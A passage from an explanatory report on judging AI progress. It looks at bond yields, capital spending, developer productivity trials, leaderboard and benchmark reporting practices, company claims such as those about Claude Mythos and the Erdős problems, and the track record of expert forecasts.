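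These changes are implausibly large when added up over 30 releases. For the yearly chance of an extreme outcome to fall by a total of 2.93 percentage points, it must have started at 2.93 percent or higher, unless it rose between releases. A yearly chance of 2.93 percent implies a 59 percent chance of an extreme outcome within 30 years, which few bond investors can have believed in 2022.

A change in the chance of an extreme outcome also can't be the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a smaller risk of it should raise both prices by the same percentage. But ordinary long-term bonds gained more, so investors seem to have lowered their inflation forecasts as well.

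Other explanations allow yields to fall even though investors expect AI to speed up growth. For example, the people who buy safe bonds may not be the people who gain from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent and the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In that model, workers who fear losing their income hold on to safe savings while the owners of risky assets get richer. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), uses a different model, in which wealth determines who controls AI labour, and finds that such expectations raise interest rates substantially. Theory alone evidently cannot settle whether expecting faster growth from AI raises or lowers interest rates.

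Another explanation is a *savings glut*. If AI makes rich households richer, and they save most of the gain, they will buy more bonds and push yields down. Andrews and Farboodi note that this reading is more optimistic, since everyone's consumption could still be rising.

Good news about AI might also make the US government a safer borrower. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig use the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb to show why. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue and saves only $43 billion in benefits and similar spending. Faster growth has the opposite effect. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise the value of US debt by $1.3 trillion and, if investors fully allowed for it, lower yields by about 70 basis points.

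They estimate that ten-year yields fell by an average of 9 basis points over 15 days around a release, which by their figures takes only about 0.013 points of extra annual growth to explain. Similar falls in yields can therefore mean that investors expect growth to be 0.049 points lower or 0.013 points higher, depending on the model used to interpret them.

Andrews and Farboodi found little support in other prices for the explanation that investors had come to see US government debt as safer. If they had, the cost of insuring against a default should have fallen, but it mostly moved as it would around random dates. Kung and Paron acknowledge a different weakness in the explanation, that Congress might return the extra revenue through tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003.

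None of these accounts explains why yields fell around good news but did not rise around bad news. A likely reason is that the releases classed as bad news weren't bad news. Metaculus also asks whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, and forecasters' probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases and 0.5 around the bad-news ones.

### Open and closed models

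Most of the models in Andrews and Farboodi's sample are *closed*, meaning customers can use them only through the developer. Anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open models from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases. Yields fell by about ten basis points around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open one. Across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

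If investors were responding only to technical progress, open and closed model releases should have moved yields in the same direction, because the underlying technology is similar. Björkegren suggests that investors may also care who will profit. A strong closed model may mean large profits for a few companies, while a strong open one may lead thousands of firms to borrow to build their own systems. The release dates could also have coincided with other market movements by chance, especially since there were so few releases.

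He also split releases by whether they brought the Metaculus forecast date forward or pushed it back, and found no meaningful difference between the two groups in a sample ending in August 2025. This conflicts with the revised study's main result. The samples and methods differ, so neither result is clearly wrong, but forecasters should treat the contrast between good and bad news as provisional.

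### Claims and forecasts mixed into the dates

On release day, investors learn what a company says about its model and, from early users, something about what the model can do. An event study measures their reaction to both. If a company published an exaggerated test score and investors believed it, bond yields would move just as they would if the score were accurate.

The timing suggests that claims and rumours account for part of the fall in yields. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release, when only a few outsiders had tried the model. METR, for example, received a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days early. Yields were still lower six weeks after the release, when testers would have exposed the crudest exaggerations, but the evidence for this longer window is weak. Some corrections take longer. A window of 30 trading days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview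 in April 2026 would end in May, before Epoch AI published its review in June.

Researchers could separate the effect of capability from the effect of claims by comparing releases whose claims later held up with releases whose claims did not. Neither study does this. Björkegren comes closest by comparing models by their ratings on LMArena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers and so judge the answers rather than the developer's announcement. The movement in yields did not depend meaningfully on a model's rating, which is evidence against using yields to measure capability, though his estimates are imprecise.

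Sorting releases by Metaculus forecasts introduces the forecasters' errors. If those errors are unrelated to the bond market, they would only shrink the measured difference in yield changes between good and bad releases. Suppose yields fall 20 basis points after good releases and don't move after bad ones, and one release in five is put in the wrong group. If the groups are the same size, the study would find falls of 16 and 4 basis points, a difference of 12 instead of 20.

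Errors that forecasters share with investors are more damaging. If both groups believe the same exaggerated announcement, the Metaculus date moves earlier, yields move too, and the study counts the release as good news even though AI has not advanced any faster. The study would then be measuring the effect of hype on both groups. Some releases were also very close together. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later, so the study classified both using largely the same forecasts.

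### Capital spending

Unlike bond investors, the companies building data centres have put hundreds of billions of dollars directly into AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, describes a usual sequence for new technologies in which capabilities improve and costs fall, firms then invest and adopt, and productivity rises later. Capital spending is therefore a late signal of AI's capabilities and an early signal of its economic effects.

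Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| Year | Capital spending | As a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (mostly company forecasts) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (the two economists' estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

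The figures include spending outside the United States and some unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Even so, the 2026 share is well above the peak of about 1.5 percent that telecommunications companies reached in the late 1990s.

Wachter and Wachter use AI spending to infer what the companies expect. A profit-seeking company adds data centres until the next one would barely repay its cost. In the simplest version of their model, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to how productive that capital is, so a company that triples its data centres must expect each unit of computing to be worth much more than before. They calculate that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the investment planned through 2027.

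Because this sector starts small, that jump alone would add about 5 percentage points to US output by 2030. They then allowed a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years, which matches the spread of industry forecasts. These scenarios add between 5 and 58 points by 2030. They also cite a much lower estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who studied which tasks AI could take over and expected productivity to rise by about 0.7 points over ten years.

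Their results also weaken the argument that low interest rates rule out fast growth. In their model, expected long-run growth is about 7 percent a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point because uncertainty about the outcome makes investors want safe assets.

Inferring AI progress from capital spending assumes that companies are good judges of that progress. Spending shows what managers expect, and they may have been persuaded by the same claims as everyone else. They may also invest because they fear losing customers to a rival, even when they doubt that the industry will earn its money back. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies were right that internet traffic would grow enormously, but many built more cable than they could sell and went bankrupt.

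### Who is paying for the data centres

Capital spending is a more convincing sign of confidence when a company uses its own money, but some of the money for data centres comes from outside the companies building them. Wachter and Wachter report that Oracle, whose capital spending was $21 billion in its 2025 financial year, began a $50 billion financing programme in February 2026 to pay for construction planned for the year to May 2027.

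Circular financing can inflate a supplier's revenue, and it can also turn one decision into several announcements. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer signs a $10 billion contract with a cloud company, which uses $7 billion of it to buy the chip maker's chips. The three announcements add up to $27 billion, but all of the money came from the chip maker, and $7 billion of it has returned. The chips exist, so they can be included in an estimate of how much computing power AI developers will have, but the three announcements are evidence of only one company's confidence in AI, the chip maker's.

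The estimates in the table are partly circular in this way. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 figure for Amazon partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use Amazon's own AI chips, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Some of the demand that appears to justify Amazon's spending may therefore be funded by Amazon itself.

Borrowing can lead a company to build even when it doubts that demand will arrive, because lenders bear part of the risk. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and will be worth $200 million if demand arrives and nothing if it doesn't. A company paying in cash should build it only if it thinks demand is at least 50 percent likely. If the company instead puts $20 million into a separate business that borrows the other $80 million at 5 percent, it keeps $116 million after repaying the loan if demand arrives and loses only its $20 million if it doesn't. Building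 is then worthwhile if demand is at least about 17 percent likely.

Lenders who understood this risk would charge far more than 5 percent. Borrowing therefore distorts the signal most when lenders can't see the risk well enough to price it. The problem is smaller when Amazon or Microsoft borrows directly, since the company would have to repay the debt from its other profits.

Borrowing on this scale could also affect the interest rates that Chow and his co-authors proposed watching. Andrews and Farboodi mention economists who expect demand for AI investment to push rates up. If it does, a forecaster might take higher real rates as evidence that bond investors had come to expect transformative AI, when heavy borrowing by data-centre builders had caused the rise, whether or not the builders' expectations were sound.

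## Claimed capabilities put to the test

Share prices, bond yields and capital spending reflect what people expect AI to do. Researchers can test claims about its capabilities by timing people who work with it or scoring its answers.

### Developers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known comparison, a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Because they had listed the tasks beforehand, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting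 the work into smaller pieces.

The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered them money for accuracy. The table converts the answers into the time needed for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI:

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
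| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 (confidence interval 102 to 139) |

AI made the developers slower, but after months of using it they still believed it had made them faster. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time the tasks took, so they misjudged the effect of AI specifically rather than their work in general. Some said working with AI took less effort, which could make a slow task feel quick, but the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

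The slowdown applies to a narrow setting. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers knew them very well, so an AI tool could add little to their knowledge. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI slows down programmers in general, or that later models would slow down these developers.

### Why the follow-up broke down

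METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new recruits took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

METR considers these results, a speed-up of about 1.04 to 1.2 times, unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others from taking part.

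Suppose a developer has two tasks that take ten hours by hand and one hour with AI, and eight tasks that take two hours either way. AI halves the total, from 36 hours to 18. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find that AI saves no time. The real bias is smaller, since most developers and tasks stayed in the trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. Developers could therefore predict, to some extent, where AI would be useful.

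*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that people online soon presented the returning developers' result as an "18% productivity boost". METR had made no such claim, and the number came from ten people in an experiment that its organisers didn't trust.

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents estimated AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR suspects that the highest estimates are exaggerated. But a programmer who uses AI to build something they would never otherwise have attempted may produce more value without finishing their usual tasks any faster.

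### Publishing the best score

Companies can also exaggerate without publishing a false number, by taking a test many times and reporting the best result. LMArena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, let companies do this with unreleased models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private versions that Meta entered before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

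To see how much chance affects a score, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two copies. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the 17-point gap is unremarkable. A company that could choose which score to report after seeing both would naturally choose the higher one.

The gain from picking the highest-scoring entry grows with the number of entries. A margin of error of 21 points implies a standard deviation of about 11. If a company entered 27 identical copies of a model whose true score was 1,060, the best copy would score about 1,082 on average. With two copies, the best would average about 1,066.

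LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the gain from private testing at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It fairly objected that the much larger gains in the researchers' simulation, up to about 100 points, depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. LMArena added that the bias disappears as users cast new votes. If a model enters the public leaderboard with 3,000 votes that overrate it by 11 points and collects another 27,000, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The error is therefore largest just after release, when journalists report the ranking and investors react to it.

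Choosing the best of several versions isn't deceptive if that version really is better and customers receive it. Meta's Maverick reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard in April 2025 with a version "optimized for conversationality", slightly different from the one available to users, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Users were puzzled that the public version seemed worse than models ranked below Maverick. LMArena promised to label some scores provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

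Companies can also train for the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of LMArena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the site. The model's win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent as the share of LMArena data rose from zero to 70 percent, but the model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that a language model, not human voters, had judged those answers, so the result doesn't show how much a real rating would rise. Several of the researchers disclosed that they work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

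These problems also affect Björkegren's comparison of bond yields with LMArena ratings, because developers can influence which version of a model users vote on.

### One correct answer or sixteen

A company reporting a test score also has to decide how many attempts to count. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, ran every question six times and used the results to calculate several kinds of score. These are the scores for one of Google's own models, Gemini 4 Carbon:

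| What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|
| At least one correct answer in 16 tries, four on each question in a group | 100% |
| At least one correct answer in four tries at one question | 97.0% |
| A correct answer on a single try | 95.6% |
| Four correct answers in four tries at one question | 93.8% |
| All 16 answers in a group correct | 80.5% |

Google could honestly advertise any of these figures. The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when all 16 answers to a question had to be correct. Their mistakes are concentrated on particular questions. If Gemini 4 Carbon instead had an independent 4.4 percent chance of failing on every try, it would get all 16 right only about 49 percent of the time.

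Single-try scores can hide progress as well as weakness. Between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and its successor, Fable 5.2, the single-try score rose about 8 points, from 85.7 to 93.4 percent, while the score for getting all 16 tries right rose 24 points, from 49.7 to 73.7 percent. The second improvement should matter more to a forecaster who wants to know when companies can leave a task to AI unsupervised.

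The exam can't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. Individual volunteers answered 90.8 percent of the original questions in the final set correctly, even after the researchers had dropped any that fewer than three out of four volunteers could solve.

### Separating two claims about Mythos

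Epoch AI's review of Claude Mythos Preview found a clear jump in exploiting software flaws but an unclear one in finding them. The review also explains why informed people disagreed about the model. Some sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on security tests, but several of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Many of the tests were also saturated, meaning the best models already scored so close to the maximum that a better one could hardly stand out.

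Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation and including newer, harder ones, into one index. The April version was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The jump is therefore real, though its size is uncertain. The index depends partly on the companies, since many of the scores came from developers' own reports. Of the four tests that contributed most to the jump, one was Anthropic's and another came from the UK's AI Security Institute.

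Epoch AI had no unsaturated test of finding software flaws, so it relied on reports from users. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the project's leader saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main gains were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered.

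Anthropic's claim of a "leap" was sound for exploiting software flaws but exaggerated for finding them. Researchers could settle the remaining doubt by giving old and new models the same budget to search the same software.

### Claims about unsolved mathematics

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website listing which are still open. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

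Bloom called Weil's claim a dramatic misrepresentation. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. The Decoder explained that "open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post, and the researchers admitted the mistake. Sellke's wording had been accurate, and the claim became false when Weil restated it.

Hobbyists made a similar mistake that Christmas. Kevin Barreto, a student, announced that AI had solved Erdős Problem 333, and within hours someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. On 4 January Barreto and his friend Liam Price had an AI solution to Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Barreto also used a program called Aristotle to check the proof's logic, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Both checks were necessary because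 confirming that a proof is valid doesn't show whether it is new.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI published the proof with a paper in which nine leading mathematicians confirmed it and assessed its importance. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to a top journal "without any hesitation". By November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude's help. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so no one had to trust Anthropic or read it all. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

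Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the withdrawn October claim as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier", but the unit distance proof came only seven months later. A claim found to be false should no longer count as evidence of progress, though it is rarely strong evidence that progress has slowed.

A list of solved problems should also state how many were tried. A Google DeepMind team reported in May that its best system had solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it tried, or about 2.5 percent. In September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) set out a stricter test of 68 significant problems that Bloom chose, all open as of August. The problems are already written in Lean, and each system must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. A company therefore can't pick the problems after seeing which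 ones its model solved.

### Anthropic's figures about itself

Unlike a proof, a company's claims about its own work are hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic said in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May. A headline in The Decoder raised this to over 90 percent. Anthropic's October securities filing did give a figure above 90 percent, but for September, as Infobae reported that month.

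Engineers were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, which Anthropic called "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. By the third quarter, the multiple was over 45. It is hard to believe that engineers became more than five times as productive within a few months. As code becomes easier to produce, its volume becomes a weaker measure of useful work.

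The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up work. Suppose an engineer spends one day a week typing code and four days deciding what to build, reviewing work and waiting for experiments. If Claude wrote all the code instantly, its share would be 100 percent, but the engineer would finish five days' work in four, a speed-up of 1.25. Claude also helps with the other four days, so the real gain could be much larger. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

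Claude judged some of the results in the June essay. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May, but another copy of Claude decided what counted as success. Anthropic also took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked Claude what to do next. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time. Because Anthropic had picked moments at which the researchers chose badly, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than they do. An earlier model scored 51 percent, and the improvement is more informative, provided the judge didn't simply favor answers more like its own.

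One result in the essay is much harder to inflate because it is measured in running time. Anthropic asks each new model to make a small AI training program run faster while still passing a fixed set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The test covers only a small part of AI research.

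*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic made in September. According to the company's own post, the figure was below 1 percent in February, people supervised the work, and the estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's models. The rise is so large that some of it is probably real, but Claude's share can grow without people handing over any of their work. If staff lead 100 projects and Claude starts leading 35 extra ones that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude's share is about 26 percent and the staff still lead 100 projects. Anthropic's June essay describes work of this kind, including more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April to reduce one type of error. The supervisor of that work thought a person would have needed four years to do it. Forecasts that rely on such company-reported gains therefore depend on how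 much the extra projects matter.

Outsiders occasionally get to examine a company's argument before it is final. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and published two versions of its review. The second version accounted for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

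## How expert forecasts of AI have fared

Enough expert forecasts about AI have now reached their dates to check, and they have more often underestimated than overestimated what AI systems can do. If inflated claims had made experts too optimistic, most of the advances they forecast would have arrived late.

### A tournament that ended before ChatGPT

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The 169 participants were experts in subjects such as AI and climate change, and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, so the excitement that followed can't have influenced the forecasts.

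The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have an answer. On four questions about AI, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 7.2% | 25% |
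| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A common way to grade such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3 percent scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6 percent scores 0.84. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

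The four surprises are little more evidence than one would be, because the same improvement in language models caused all of them. They show that the participants badly misjudged that improvement, but not that they would misjudge four unrelated things.

The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on all six questions, which made them less accurate on these two and more accurate on the four about AI. Perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field, and AI was the field where optimism was justified, but two fields are too few to be sure.

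Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

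### Forecasts made during the boom

Forecasters who had seen ChatGPT did better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with test scores at the end of 2025. The respondents expected 40 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7. They expected 60 percent on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and the best score was 72.6. Their forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. It was too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs. They expected 88 percent, and the score was 81 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Overall, these respondents had little or no bias.

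Longer-range forecasts were wrong again. The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public since mid-2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys meant to map the full range of views. Benjamin Todd, a panelist who writes about AI forecasting, later scored his own forecasts and those of others. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in August 2025 he forecast a best score of 32 percent on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, more than most panelists did. The best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026.

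The panel's coding forecasts fared no better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that even the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters predicted a best score of 60 percent or more in 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. According to Todd, the best score was 53 percent at the end of 2025.

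Todd blames two mistakes of his own. He assumed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow halfway back to its earlier trend. He also underestimated how steady the progress was on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large as one from 10 to 20. If a score is doubling each year and has just risen by two points, a forecast of two more points the next year will be too low.

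*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts from LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey covered METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened, the record at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

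Respondents to the same survey also forecast when AI would reach a horizon of eight hours at that success rate. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, its recent pace, it would grow from 3.1 hours to eight in about five and a half months, by late October 2026. At the older pace of a doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours in February 2027. Even if this extrapolation is off by a year, it will be more accurate than the experts' median forecast.

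Panelists have revised their forecasts slowly. In mid-2025 they estimated AI's importance by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered again nine months later, the average estimate rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

The panel also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' benchmark score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched the superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an obvious interest in the answer,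 replied in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, so AI had only matched how people performed then. That is a fair objection to the measurement. De Neufville, a forecaster who had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best people, thinks it is now close.

Hype may still have affected the experts' forecasts. Suppose caution makes a forecaster's predicted date five years too late, and enthusiastic announcements move it two years earlier. The forecast is then three years too late, and the announcements have made it more accurate. The scored record can show only the total error, but that is enough to reject the idea that hype left experts expecting too much of AI's abilities.

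### Dates from people with a stake

Company leaders have stronger reasons to exaggerate than panelists do. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. The deadline for the 90 percent prediction passed in September 2025.

Whether Amodei was right depends on whose code he meant. Anthropic's own figures for the share of its code written by AI passed 80 percent in May 2026 and 90 percent in September 2026, so his prediction came true there about a year late. There is no good count for the world's software as a whole. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a news page on a site that tracks public predictions about AI, links the claim to a study that Ars Technica reported in October. The study found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because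 people had to review it all. This counts against reading Amodei's prediction as a forecast of productivity, but not against the prediction itself, which covered only the share of code written by AI.

Todd concludes that company leaders were generally slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months, and by Anthropic's figures, Amodei's prediction falls at the slow end of that range. Sceptics have made worse errors. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the breakthroughs in mathematics that followed, and the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

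The leaders of Google DeepMind have recently given shorter timelines for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across almost all mental work. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years. Digg reported in November that his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent. Google DeepMind benefits if investors believe them. However, Legg's date is hard to attribute to the current boom, since he gave 2028 as his central estimate on his blog in 2011.

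Anyone who wants to score these forecasts needs to know what would count as success, by when, and with what probability:

| Forecast | Deadline | Probability | How to decide whether it came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 90% of code | September 2025 | None given | Unclear, because he didn't say whose code |
| Hassabis, AGI | October 2028 to October 2029 | None given | He has proposed asking whether an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity |
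| Legg, "Minimal AGI" | End of 2027 | 65% | Depends on his definition |
| LEAP's median expert, AGI | End of 2099 | 80% | More than half the panel agrees that AGI exists |

Legg's 65 percent forecast will earn a Brier score of 0.12 if the event happens in time and 0.42 if it doesn't. Neither result would show whether 65 percent was the right probability, but the average score over dozens of such forecasts would show whether a forecaster was consistently overconfident.

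Many other statements can't be scored at all. In March 2025 Todd wrote that the leap after 2026 "might take us into beyond-human-level problem solving". He now thinks AI has arguably reached that level in mathematics, but because he wrote "might", he wouldn't have been wrong if AI had stalled. When leaders make both dated and vague predictions, people will usually remember whichever came true.

### Later, then much sooner

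The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its dates more often than almost any other group, so its record helps show why forecasters change their estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained in April 2025 that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, had already moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. They kept 2027 in the title because he still considered it the most likely single year. If he gave 2027 a 25 percent chance, 2028 a 20 percent chance and each later year less, 2027 would be the most likely year even though more than half the probability lay after it. Readers who took the title as the team's best guess were therefore expecting the event too early from the start.

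The milestones below differ somewhat, so the dates are only roughly comparable:

| When published | Whose forecast | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2028, a year later than his median the previous summer |
| February 2026 | Kokotajlo | Full automation of coding | 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | Around the end of 2028 |
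| November 2026 | All the forecasters | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

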